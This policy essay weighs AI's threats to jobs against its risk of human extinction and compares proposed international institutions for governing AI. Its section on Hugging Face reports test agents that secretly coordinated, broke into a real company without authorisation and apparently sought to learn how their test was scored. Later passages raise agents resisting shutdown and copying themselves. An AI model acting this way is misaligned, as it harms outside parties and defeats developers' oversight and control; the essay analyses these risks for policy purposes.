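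Economists can agree on what would settle many of these arguments. The case against AI would become much stronger if the gap spread to workers in their thirties, or if unemployment rose sharply in exposed occupations that people can't do from home.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had asked them to. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

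The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in September that safeguards were "unravelling" after AI agents bypassed test controls, according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). The panel said the incident had exposed weaknesses in how developers isolate networks, protect passwords and access keys, monitor agents and train increasingly autonomous systems. Most of these are ordinary security failures that a competent company can fix. Training is harder to fix because nobody knows how to guarantee that a model trained to get high scores won't look for forbidden ways of getting them.

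The incident is strong evidence that AI agents will sometimes take harmful actions nobody authorised, and that large numbers of them can do so together. It is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration because the victim was a real company. It also shows that a leading developer can be slow to notice what its own agents have done. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

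But although people had lost track of what the agents were doing, OpenAI could still contain them once it found out. METR's explanation also makes the agents sound more like cheating students than conquerors. Safety researchers would reply that such cheating is what worries them. They have long argued that an AI system can do harm without hating anyone, because breaking rules is a useful way to achieve almost any goal, including a good mark in a test. What happened in July fits both descriptions, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

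To cause human extinction, AI systems would have to stay out of their developers' reach, get enough money and computing power to keep running, and then overcome everybody who tried to stop them. Nobody has seen them do any of these things. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that models could not yet manage all the steps needed to copy themselves and survive independently. Developers have released considerably more capable models since then, so the judgement is less reassuring than it was.

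Suppose catastrophe requires four steps, starting with unauthorised action, and somebody thinks each has a 50% chance of happening if the previous ones do. The chance of all four is then about 6%. The events of July make the first step certain, which raises the total to 12.5%. Somebody who thought each step had only a 20% chance would go from 0.16% to 0.8%. Both people should be more worried than before, but their estimates still differ greatly because they disagree about the three remaining steps, on which the events of July provide little evidence. Gradual disempowerment would not follow this sequence, so these estimates don't cover it.

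### Where the probabilities come from

Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity is a personal judgement. He knows far more about neural networks than almost anyone else, but he has no observed cases of civilisations building superintelligence from which to calculate the risk.

Asking more experts helps only a little. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Participants asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, gave a median answer of 5%. The median was 10% among those asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. These estimates are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different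 people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted himself, but the change of wording was enough to double the estimate.

A weather forecaster's probabilities are judgements too, but anyone can check them by seeing whether it rains on about a fifth of the days when she gives a 20% chance of rain. Nobody can check Hinton's estimate this way. Humanity's survival through the century would be compatible with a risk of either 1% or 20%, and if humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to check the estimate.

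These numbers show that many of the people who understand the technology best think the danger is real, and politicians who dismiss it as science fiction are overruling them. But a minister shouldn't use the 10% figure in a cost-benefit calculation as if it came from the same kind of source as the unemployment rate.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the whole debate starts from the wrong picture of AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to have large effects, as electricity did, but they think it will probably take decades to transform the economy and that people can remain in charge while it does.

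Their main reason is that inventing something is much quicker than putting it to use. After researchers develop a better model, companies have to build products around it, and then hospitals, banks and factories have to change how they work. These changes are especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, because customers and regulators want proof that a system is reliable. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the modest employment effects so far are unsurprising, even though AI's test scores have improved very quickly. Workers would also have more time to adapt than Sanders or Gates fears.

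Narayanan and Kapoor use a similar argument to doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. Even a very capable AI system can't do much harm, they say, unless somebody gives it power, and nobody sensible would put a system in charge of something important before it had proved itself on less important tasks. A system that interpreted its instructions in a dangerously literal way would probably fail long before then. They therefore prefer policies that make society more resilient, such as better defences against hacking, to policies that restrict powerful AI to a few closely supervised companies. They worry that such restrictions would concentrate power and leave society with a single point of failure.

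The events at Hugging Face count against the second argument because the agents did their damage during a test, before any cautious customer could turn them down. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against a system that escapes from its developer. However, the UN panel's list of weaknesses suggests that better ordinary security, which Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend, might have prevented much of the harm.

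They also accept that their view has limits. Later in 2025 they wrote a joint article with forecasters from the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster change. The two groups agreed that AI able to do essentially everything people can would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. They mostly disagree about whether that will happen, and AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to make it happen. The sceptical case is still a good reason to doubt confident predictions of disaster, but not to leave the most capable systems uninspected.

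### What can wait

Governments that wait another year before acting on jobs will know considerably more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update their main results every month, and data on two or three more summers of graduates will show whether Fairlie and Wu looked too early. Waiting would also help governments choose the right remedy, since a tax on AI would do very little for young workers whose real problem is remote work. Lambert and Schindler think firms can overcome the problems of remote work by managing beginners better, whereas an AI-driven collapse in junior hiring would call for more dramatic policies.

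Young people would bear most of the harm from waiting. Those who start their careers in a bad market often earn less for years afterwards, and a government that acts in 2029 can't undo a bad start in 2026. Gates's worry about acting too late is therefore reasonable, but governments can prepare without deciding who is right about the cause. A parliament could pass a law today that would automatically extend unemployment benefits and fund retraining once unemployment in exposed occupations passed a set level. If the sceptics turned out to be right, the law would cost almost nothing.

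Waiting produces much less evidence about existential risk than about job losses. If the true chance of extinction were 1% a year, humanity would still have about a 90% chance of surviving the next ten years. Someone who initially thought a 1% annual risk and no risk were equally likely should therefore still think, after a decade without a catastrophe, that there was about a 47% chance the danger was real.

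This doesn't justify every proposed precaution. If any chance of extinction, however small, outweighed all other considerations, governments would have to obey whoever could describe the most frightening scenario. Precautions can also do harm. A long halt to AI development might delay a medicine, and the deaths of patients in the meantime would be irreversible too. Nobody can measure how much safety the halt would add.

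The sensible course is to act early on measures that are cheap or easy to reverse, such as outside inspections and short delays, and to decide in advance what would justify more. Regulators have no past extinctions from which to estimate the risk, but they can count break-ins, near misses and failed shutdowns if companies have to report them. An agent that kept operating after its developer had tried to switch it off would be much more worrying than anything METR described in July. Governments could agree now, before any of them knows whose company would be involved, that such an event would trigger a pause.

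Any body that regulated both dangers would therefore need a different standard of proof for each. It would act on extinction too late or not at all if it waited for the kind of statistics that economists want before they blame AI for job losses. But if it treated employment with the caution appropriate to extinction, it might stop thousands of firms from using harmless software because of a 19% gap that may have a lot to do with working from home.

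## Which parts of each problem cross borders?

A government needs an international agreement only for problems it can't solve alone. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* lists labour displacement alongside loss of control and describes AI's risks as "transboundary", which suggests that both problems need an international agreement. Whether they do depends on where the harm occurs and who can prevent it.

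When a factory poisons a river, the harm to fishermen downstream is an externality, whether or not they live in the same country as the factory's owner. If they do, their parliament can make him clean up the river. If they live across a border, their government has to bargain with his to get it cleaned up. Even then, a treaty may be unnecessary if the country downstream can protect itself cheaply, for example by filtering the water.

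### One careless country is enough

No country could filter out a runaway AI system. Its safety would depend on the precautions of every country able to build one. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described several ways in which separate efforts can combine into shared protection. If x₁ to x_n are the efforts of n countries, the protection X that they all get could be:

- **The sum:** X = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_n. Cuts in carbon emissions work like this, since a tonne counts the same wherever it comes from.
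- **The weakest link:** X = min(x₁, …, x_n). If each landowner on an island builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast, the sea comes in over the lowest part.
- **The best shot:** X = max(x₁, …, x_n). If several laboratories look for a vaccine, everyone can use the best one.

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett used smallpox as an example of a weakest-link problem. As long as one country still had cases, the virus could return to all the others.

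Keeping AI under control is close to a weakest-link problem. Suppose ten countries can each train a model capable of killing everyone. Nine of them each have a 0.1% chance of causing this disaster in a given year, and the tenth, which skips most safety tests, has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one country causes it that year is then about 5.9%. If the nine careful countries halved their own risks at great expense, the total would fall to about 5.4%. If the tenth country matched the other nine instead, it would fall to about 1%. The nine would do better to pay for safety in the tenth than to spend more on their own.

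There are few links now because American and Chinese companies do most of the frontier work. There would be many more if training became much cheaper, or if somebody stole or published the weights of a dangerous model.

The usual worry about shared protection is that countries will free-ride, enjoying others' precautions without taking any themselves. Hirshleifer found that free-riding is a smaller problem under the weakest-link rule, because a country that neglects its own precautions loses its own protection too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with people who chose their contributions in turn, and the results strongly supported the theory.

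But that result assumes that nobody gains by being careless. Suppose precautions cost each of two countries 1, and avoiding disaster is worth 3 to each, but only if both take precautions. If both do, each gets 2. A country that skips them gets 0, so it has no reason to cheat. Its only risk in taking them is that the other country cheats, which would leave it paying 1 for nothing. Now suppose that a country that skips precautions while the other takes them also wins a commercial or military lead worth 4. Cheating then beats cooperating by 4 to 2, and the two countries face the same race as the AI companies. Even without that lead, a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated, and so values avoiding disaster at only 0.5, has no reason to spend 1 on precautions.

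This is why verification is so important and so difficult. If countries only need reassurance, inspectors can publish what they find, but if countries are racing, inspectors also have to catch those that try to disguise a forbidden training run as ordinary data-centre work. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that, where protection depends mostly on the smallest contributions, countries can design arrangements that each has an interest in keeping and that produce more cooperation than they would manage separately. Designing one for AI would be much harder if governments disagreed about how dangerous AI was.

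Safety research is closer to a best-shot problem. If one laboratory discovered how to make a model reliably accept correction, every country could use the method. Under Hirshleifer's theory, free-riding should be worst here, because each country can wait for another to pay for the discovery. That is a good argument for an international research fund, which would need no inspectors.

However, some routes to existential risk are mostly domestic. A tax office whose officials no longer understand its AI's decisions is mainly a problem for its own country. If gradual disempowerment is a real danger, a country can guard against it by keeping human judges, whatever its neighbours do, though keeping human soldiers would be harder.

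### Most harm to workers stays at home

An insurer that replaces its clerks keeps the savings, while the clerks, their families and the benefits system bear the costs. Kandasamy correctly calls this an externality, but it usually stays within one country. That country's government can tax the insurer, pay the clerks unemployment benefits, retrain them and change the law on dismissal.

One country's unemployment insurance doesn't depend on what other countries provide. A Finnish clerk's benefits are worth just as much if Brazil pays none. Kandasamy argues that countries differ more in how well they redistribute than in how fast they automate. Denmark and Sweden have some of the world's highest concentrations of industrial robots, yet their inequality is among the lowest in the OECD. They spend roughly ten times the share of national income that the United States does on helping people into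 work. Neither needed a treaty to do this, though other countries may struggle to copy them because both are small and rich, with strong unions.

### The argument of 1919

The founding document of the International Labour Organization, written in 1919, contains a classic statement of the international case for protecting workers. It was originally part of the Treaty of Versailles, according to Oxford Public International Law. The preamble says that any nation's failure to adopt humane conditions is "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve their own. A mill owner who had to give his workers an eight-hour day would lose orders to a foreign mill with a twelve-hour day.

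Foreign competition could deter countries from protecting jobs against AI. Suppose a country makes its accounting firms consult their staff for a year before automating. Foreign firms automate at once and charge half as much, so the domestic firms lose their customers and their staff lose their jobs anyway. A parliament that expects this may never pass the law, even if every other parliament wants the same law.

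The argument applies mainly to work that people can buy from abroad. Parents in Paris, for example, won't switch to a nursery in Hanoi because it has fewer staff. The argument is also much stronger against protecting jobs than against supporting workers who lose them. A country that lets its accountants automate and supports those who lose their jobs does not make its accounting firms slower than foreign ones, though it needs enough tax revenue to pay for the support.

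Outsourcing workers in the Philippines made a modern version of the argument in November. According to the Daily Tribune's *BPO employees to halt work if AI threats not resolved* (2026), the workers' group BPO Employees Solidarity threatened a national work stoppage and complained that a digital trade agreement among Southeast Asian countries has no enforceable protections against displacement by AI. Common rules might stop member countries from undercutting one another, but most of the industry's customers are in North America, and the agreement would not bind them.

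### When the customer is abroad

The harm from job displacement can cross borders. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that a government can compensate the losers from new technology only if the winners live in the same country. Many poorer countries depend on selling cheap labour or natural resources. If AI reduces the world's need for either, the price of what these countries sell falls, and the gains go mainly to people their governments can't tax.

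Korinek and Stiglitz illustrate this with a country that exports natural resources. Rich countries combine the resources N with skilled labour L to produce world output Y:

Y = L^γ N^(1 − γ)

In competitive markets, the exporters receive a share 1 − γ of output. Suppose output is 100 and AI reduces that share from 0.3 to 0.2 by making production less wasteful. The exporters' income falls from 30 to 20, and output would have to rise to 150 to restore it. The exporting country loses this income even though AI has replaced none of its workers and its government has done nothing wrong.

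Call-centre work is a similar export. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* reports that outsourcing employs nearly 2 million Filipinos and brings in more than 8% of the country's GDP, with about 70% of the work coming from North America. Avoiding AI at home would not protect these workers, because a client abroad, such as a bank in Chicago, may decide to automate their jobs. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that two in three people use AI tools in some rich economies, compared with close to 5% in many low-income countries, so customers will often be ready to automate long before their suppliers are.

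Suppose country A hosts the AI companies, and its banks spend $1 billion a year on phone support, with $400 million going to 10,000 workers in A and $600 million to 60,000 workers in country B. AI then takes over half the calls in each country. The banks save $500 million in wages and pay $100 million of it to AI companies in A. The table excludes the cost of running the AI and is based on the assumption that half of the displaced workers eventually find other work at their old pay.

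| $ million a year | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' savings, after paying for AI | +400 | 0 |
| AI companies' revenue | +100 | 0 |
| Lost wages | −200 | −300 |
| **Total at first** | **+300** | **−300** |
| Wages from new jobs | +100 | +150 |
| **Total later** | **+400** | **−150** |

Country A's government can compensate its own workers for all their losses. It could take $200 million of the $500 million that its banks and AI companies gained, pay the 5,000 displaced workers their full old wages, and still leave the country richer.

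B's government can't do the same. It can pay benefits, but the money has to come from other people in B, so this spreads the loss but doesn't reduce it. If it taxes wages at 20%, it loses $60 million of revenue just as 30,000 people need help. Banning AI in B's call centres wouldn't help, because the AI answers the calls in A. Retraining is the most useful thing B can do alone, and the figures in the table are already based on half of the displaced workers finding equally good jobs.

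Together, the two countries end up $250 million better off. A could pay B the missing $150 million and keep $250 million, so neither would be worse off. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no international system exists to make such payments, and that governments focused on their own citizens would have little interest in one. They argue that rich countries would be wise to share the gains anyway, because poorer countries might otherwise turn against globalisation.

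A may not owe B anything, however, since A's banks have only switched to a cheaper supplier. If B deserves compensation for losing the calls to AI, then A's former call-centre workers presumably deserved compensation from B when the calls first went abroad. Customers change suppliers constantly, and trade would be impractical if they had to compensate each one they left. B's claim is stronger if its workers helped to build their replacement. CNA reports that companies have trained AI on recordings of help-desk calls, and it interviewed a Filipino quality analyst who corrected an AI tool's errors before the tool took over his job.

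So far, B's loss is mostly hypothetical. Employment in Philippine contact centres rose from 1.62 million to 1.68 million in 2025, and the industry expects 1.73 million in 2026, according to SunStar's *PH contact centers add 60K jobs amid AI*. In *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, the economist JC Punongbayan cites an ILO review from June which found that large-scale displacement remained limited, but he warns that hiring might have been stronger without AI. India's figures are more mixed. Outsourcing as a whole added 135,000 jobs in the last fiscal year, but the largest IT firms added only 17 in the first nine months of that year.

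Punongbayan identifies another threat to Filipino jobs in American attempts to protect jobs at home. The Keep Call Centers in America Bill, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would discourage companies from sending call center work abroad, and the US communications regulator has made similar proposals. Unlike job losses from AI, the harm to Filipino workers would come from a deliberate policy of keeping work in the US. An international agreement on jobs might therefore do as much good by limiting government policies that harm foreign workers as by limiting AI.

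### The minimum tax and its American exemption

Taxation can turn a domestic remedy into an international problem. If a country taxes its AI companies to support displaced workers, the companies may book their profits in a country with lower taxes, and governments may compete to offer the lowest rate. Economists disagree about how serious this is. Speck (2026), in *Dyrda et al.: Global Ripple Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms*, summarises research on the 2017 US tax changes, which found that multinational companies spread the effects of one country's reforms to others. But Milin, in *Why Doesn't the US Tax Its Big Corporations More?*, argues that higher corporate taxes would not make the United States less competitive. If she is right, the United States could tax its AI companies without waiting for other countries.

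The 2021 agreement on a 15% minimum corporate tax was designed to limit tax competition. Suppose a company books $100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%. Ignoring deductions, it owes another $10 million to reach 15%. GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) sets out who can collect it. The low-tax country has the first chance. If it declines, the parent company's home country can collect, and if that country also declines, other countries where the company operates can. The company pays $15 million in any case, so a tax haven that refuses to join gives revenue away. This is the opposite of a weakest-link problem, because other countries can make up for one that refuses to cooperate.

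The design worked against small tax havens but not against the United States. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump declared that the deal had "no force or effect" in the country unless Congress adopted it. In the same memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *The Organization for Economic Co-Operation and Development (OECD) Global Tax Deal* (2025), he asked for options for responding to foreign taxes that fell disproportionately on American companies. In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals, and the OECD announced the detailed rules on 5 January 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026).

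The exemption is large but not complete. A country can still collect the extra tax on profits that an American company's subsidiary books there (EY, 2026), but other countries can no longer collect tax that a low-tax country leaves uncollected. The United States also taxes its companies' foreign income, at a rate that Armitage and Perez (2026), in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*, put at about 14%. Campaigners were still furious, and the head of the Tax Justice Network called the deal an "alarming subjugation of state sovereignty" in the group's *OECD collapse will lock in countries' tax losses to US firms*.

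The minimum tax survives, but with a special arrangement for companies from the United States, which hosts most of the leading AI developers. More than 60 countries had implemented the tax by August 2026, GGI reports, and in September the participating countries published a procedure for reviewing one another's laws, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026). Ramos's claim in IPS Journal that the effort had "unravelled" is therefore too strong. The American exemption should still worry anyone designing an AI treaty, because it only weakened the tax, while exempting American AI models would remove much of the point of a safety agreement.

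Even the original deal would have done little for country B. The banks and AI companies book their extra profits in A, so A collects the tax, whatever the minimum rate. Korinek and Stiglitz discuss dividing a multinational's worldwide profits among countries by a formula, but a formula based on sales would also favour A, where the customers are. A formula based on employee numbers would give B less with every call centre that closed. Some countries have tried to tax digital services directly, and the United States has responded with tariffs and threats of a retaliatory tax, according to Armitage and Perez. B couldn't recover its losses with such a tax anyway, because the AI serves customers in A. It would need a share of A's gains, and A's voters, some of whom have lost call-centre jobs themselves, would have to agree to send the money abroad.

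## What international institutions have been proposed, and could they cover jobs?

A single body overseeing both existential risk and job losses would have to stop a reckless AI company and also get money to a country that had lost its call centres to AI. The main proposals for international AI institutions deal almost entirely with the first task. They address in detail how to set safety standards, check that countries follow them and punish those that don't, but most barely mention employment. Governments could adapt some of these arrangements to cover jobs, but adapting others would probably hurt the workers they were meant to help.

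### The Finnish-Norwegian call

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the proposal with the most political support. Finland and Norway launched it on 21 September with signatures from 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan were not among the signatories at launch. Leaders of other countries can still sign.

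The signatories want companies to test models before release and let qualified outsiders evaluate them. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They are more tentative about a new institution, asking UN member states to "explore creating" one that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

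Suppose states had agreed that a model's ability to copy itself to outside servers and keep running there was a threshold. If testers found this ability in a new model, the institution would call a meeting of ministers to decide what to do. The signatories don't say who would do the measuring, where the thresholds would lie, how quickly states would have to meet, or whether ministers could order the developer to stop. Speed would be important, since an institution that needed a month to arrange a meeting would have been little use after July's attack on Hugging Face.

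The signatories propose no penalty for a country that ignores the standards. That probably made the text easier to sign, but the institution would depend on countries choosing to comply.

The text doesn't mention work, wages or unemployment. It comes closest where it expresses hope that AI will strengthen economies and warns against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. But a country with excellent access to AI can still lose jobs to it.

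The simplest way to include jobs would be to add a threshold for them. States might agree to meet when a model can do, say, 80% of an accounts clerk's tasks for half the clerk's wage. This would give them early warning, but also many false alarms, since employers might not use the model. Or they might meet when employment in an occupation has fallen by, say, 10% within a year in at least five countries. This would respond to actual job losses, but a recession might have caused them, and the workers would already be out of work. A sensible institution would probably use the first threshold to start collecting data and the second to call a meeting.

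The ministers could discuss keeping a dangerous model off the market. But if a safe model made 200,000 clerks redundant, they would need money or a common labour policy to respond, and the signatories' institution would have neither.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

A proposal from 2023 has much stronger enforcement. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, designed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies or models. It would work in five steps:

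1. Member countries agree on minimum safety standards for the most capable civilian models.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law. In one version, developers need a licence to train and release large models, and large data centres need one too. A licensed data centre may not sell computing power to an unlicensed developer.
3. The IAIO audits the country, checking both that it has passed the laws and that its regulator is capable of enforcing them.
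4. A country that passes gets a certificate. Members refuse to import products that involve AI from uncertified countries, and they may also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.
5. In the strictest version, a country must apply these trade restrictions itself to keep its own certificate.

A government that punishes another country usually loses some trade, so every government would prefer to leave the punishing to others. The strict version of the IAIO addresses this problem because a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Sanctions would therefore happen unless governments acted to prevent them. Trager and colleagues admit that this pressure could also work in reverse, because if a very large market left the organisation, the others might follow or give up the strict rule.

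The IAIO resembles the existing system for regulating aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits each country's supervision of its airlines but does not punish violations. The United States can then ban the airlines of a country that falls short, and other large markets have related rules. Trager and colleagues point out that the number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft presumably account for much of that improvement.

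Their financial example has a similar problem. The share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's anti-money-laundering recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether criminals laundered less money as a result.

The import ban would work only if most of the world's large markets joined the IAIO. Suppose a government could attract $2 billion a year of extra AI business by not enforcing safety rules, and its companies export $10 billion of AI products a year. If IAIO members buy 60% of those exports, losing its certificate would cost the country $6 billion a year, so it would do better to enforce the rules. If members buy only 10%, it would lose $1 billion and gain $2 billion by not enforcing them. Customs officials would also have to recognise products that contain forbidden AI, which is much harder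 than recognising an aircraft.

Trager and colleagues would certify countries partly to protect commercial and military secrets. An international inspector who examined a laboratory closely enough to judge its safety might learn how to build the same model, so the laboratory's own government would inspect it and the IAIO would check that government's work. A small country without AI experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly. The IAIO's board would include countries with and without frontier AI companies, along with technical experts and civil society. The proposal leaves open whether the IAIO would belong to the UN, stand alone as a non-profit or be a partnership with business.

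They focus on public safety and include no rules on employment. They mention unions only among the groups that governments should consult. But they say that countries that agreed on standards could apply the same approach to other harms, so it is fair to ask how it would work for jobs.

The audit would work fairly well for a labour standard. Such a standard might require every certified country to publish data on job displacement and to pay people who lose their jobs at least half their old wage for a year. Auditors could check both requirements without seeing secret algorithms.

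The penalty would work badly. If country B, the call-centre exporter in the earlier example, couldn't afford the benefits and the IAIO refused to certify it, other members would stop buying its AI-related products, which would put more of its people out of work. An import ban makes sense against a government that chooses to tolerate dangerous laboratories, but not against one that is too poor to pay its unemployed.

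Trade law also makes the IAIO's import bans hard to extend to jobs. Trager and colleagues argue that trade agreements permit the bans because the agreements let countries protect life, health and national security, provided the measure isn't a disguised restriction on trade. A ban meant to protect accountants would look much more like a disguised restriction. If governments want to use the IAIO's design for jobs, they should keep the audits and replace the import ban with help for countries that fail an audit.

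### Borrowing from nuclear control

Politicians who want a strong AI regulator often compare AI to nuclear weapons. A candidate for UN secretary-general did so in September, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The comparison usually refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most countries to doing without nuclear weapons and promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology.

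In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) turned the comparison into a plan with four institutions. Governments would start by regulating large training runs at home. Developers would have to notify a regulator before training a frontier model, and later to provide a risk assessment or even get approval. An International AI Agency would then harmonise these national systems and monitor them. A Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the regulation by limiting imports of the most advanced chips to countries whose regulation the agency had certified. Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models in a joint project with private companies.

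The chips agreement would begin with a registry in which every advanced chip has its own number. If a country imported 50,000 chips and a random audit found only 45,000, someone might have smuggled the rest abroad or moved them to a secret data centre. If the country couldn't explain the difference, exporters would stop selling to it. It would still have the chips it had already bought, so the penalty would have little effect at first and more as newer chips came out elsewhere.

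Belfield thinks this could work because so few companies are involved. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while every item on the list of export-controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59. Regulators would have to watch only five to ten large AI developers. He expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, and would start with existing ones, such as the network of government institutes that test AI models.

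The joint project is the riskiest of the four institutions. It would replace a race between American companies with one careful programme, and it could have much better security than any company has now. But China might reasonably see a huge American-led AI project as a reason to speed up. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase of the project, when such agreements may be harder to reach.

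Inspection is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, partly because anyone who steals a model's weights can make unlimited copies, which is impossible with enriched uranium. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so a chip registry is much better at preventing new dangerous models than at finding stolen ones.

The plan also depends on training compute remaining a good guide to how dangerous a model is. Belfield accepts that his institutions would make much less sense if developers found far more efficient training methods or learned to spread training across many sites. The usual thresholds have already changed quickly. Trager and colleagues gave the example of licensing models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations. A year later, Belfield described 10²⁶ as the emerging standard, a hundred times higher. By his figures, GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵, so it would have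 needed a licence under the first threshold but not the second. Gains from later stages of training and from reasoning make such thresholds even less reliable.

The nuclear inspection system would also cover the wrong countries if applied to AI. Trager and colleagues note that inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty cover only countries without nuclear weapons, an arrangement in which the nuclear powers have a shared interest. The most dangerous AI models are likely to come from the United States and China, so an agency that inspected only other countries would miss most of the danger. If an agency found a violation in one of those two countries and referred it to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA can, either country could veto a response.

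An agency modelled on the IAEA would be poorly suited to helping clerks displaced by AI, just as nobody expects the IAEA to find work for coal miners who lose their jobs to nuclear power. None of Belfield's five phases for building the International AI Agency is about employment. He lists "societal impacts" among the subjects that government evaluations of models would cover, and evaluators could interpret that to include jobs. But governments would use his proposed checks on training runs and chips to find out whether anyone is building a dangerous model, rather than how employers will use safe ones.

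The dual mandate in the nuclear bargain is more promising for workers. Belfield would make his agency responsible for research, access to AI and sharing its benefits, as well as for safeguards. Governments might be more willing to accept inspections if they also gained something from the agency.

### A platform under the United Nations

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposed a much broader organisation, a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly. It would build on the UN's existing office for digital technologies and coordinate the agencies that already deal with parts of the subject. Every UN member could take part, which would be a considerable change, since only 7 of the 193 members had joined all seven of the main recent initiatives on AI governance and 118 had joined none.

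The platform would set standards and review whether countries complied. Experts would discuss routine risks, and national leaders would take up the most serious ones. In an emergency, countries would act together to suspend hazardous research, halt dangerous deployments or cut off money and technology. This is far more than the Finnish and Norwegian leaders asked for, and it would be very useful if it worked.

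Enforcement is the weak point. The experts would publicly evaluate each country's compliance, so that breaking the rules would damage its reputation, and they hope international conventions would gradually create binding duties. But a government that thought it was about to win a race to superintelligence would probably accept a bad rating.

The experts mention jobs only as a risk. They include "employment structure adjustments" among AI's economic effects, and a footnote to their discussion of major global risks cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that AI could affect 300 million full-time jobs. None of the 25 mechanisms they recommend, which range from watermarks to arbitration, deals with employment. The closest is long-term help with training people in poorer countries, which they intend mainly to improve those countries' ability to develop and regulate AI.

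Adding employment to this platform would be formally easy, because its main job would be to coordinate other agencies and it could invite the International Labour Organization (ILO) to join them. The ILO might then learn about new models earlier. However, no one would gain any new power to help displaced workers, and a coordinating body with 26 subjects could easily neglect employment.

### Ramos's additions

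Ramos goes into more detail than the others about what a body with a wider remit would do. She argues in IPS Journal that, besides evaluating AI's effects on people, the Finnish-Norwegian institution would need mandatory risk registries and an emergency mechanism. She also wants an independent technical body with enough experts and money to do the work.

She doesn't explain what would go into the registries. For safety, a developer might have to record the dangerous abilities testers found in each model and what it did about them. For jobs, large employers might have to record which tasks they had given to AI and how many positions they had closed or left unfilled as a result. The jobs data would come from thousands of firms that have never dealt with an AI regulator, and many of them wouldn't know how many of those positions to attribute to AI. A firm might use more AI and hire fewer graduates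 without ever having decided to replace graduates with AI.

Ramos models the technical body on the one that serves the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, which prepares an assessment of each country for members to approve by "consensus minus one". If the assessors concluded that a country was protecting its AI companies from inspection, that country couldn't block the report alone, as it could under ordinary consensus, but it could if it persuaded one other member to object. This would be easier for the United States or China than for small countries, so the rule would work best against the countries that matter least for existential risk.

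The anti-bribery system also uses a principle called functional equivalence, under which countries can have different laws as long as they get comparable results. This would suit employment well. One country could retrain displaced workers, another could top up their wages in lower-paid jobs, and assessors would check only whether people ended up with a decent income. The principle is less reassuring for safety, because two methods of containing a model may look equally good until one of them fails.

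Ramos acknowledges that deciding who attends the meetings would also be a problem. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members send officials with roughly the same responsibilities. Few countries have an AI ministry, and she says those that do haven't given it the power to investigate or punish companies. Covering jobs would make the problem worse, because a security official who could discuss a model that designs viruses would know little about wage insurance. The body might need two councils, one of labour ministers and one of technology or security ministers.

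Ramos thinks governments could create a new institution quickly if they began with what it needs to do. They quickly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. But both of those bodies had a narrow task, and the institution she proposes would have a much wider one. She also doesn't say what would happen to a country that received a bad assessment.

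### Who would share the gains?

None of these institutions would pay workers who lose their jobs. To do that, an international body would need money from the people who profit from AI.

The best-known plan of this kind is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors proposed in 2020. An AI company that voluntarily signed it would be bound to give away part of its profits for the benefit of humanity if those profits ever became enormous compared with the world economy. The clause creates no safety duties, and only accountants would need to check compliance.

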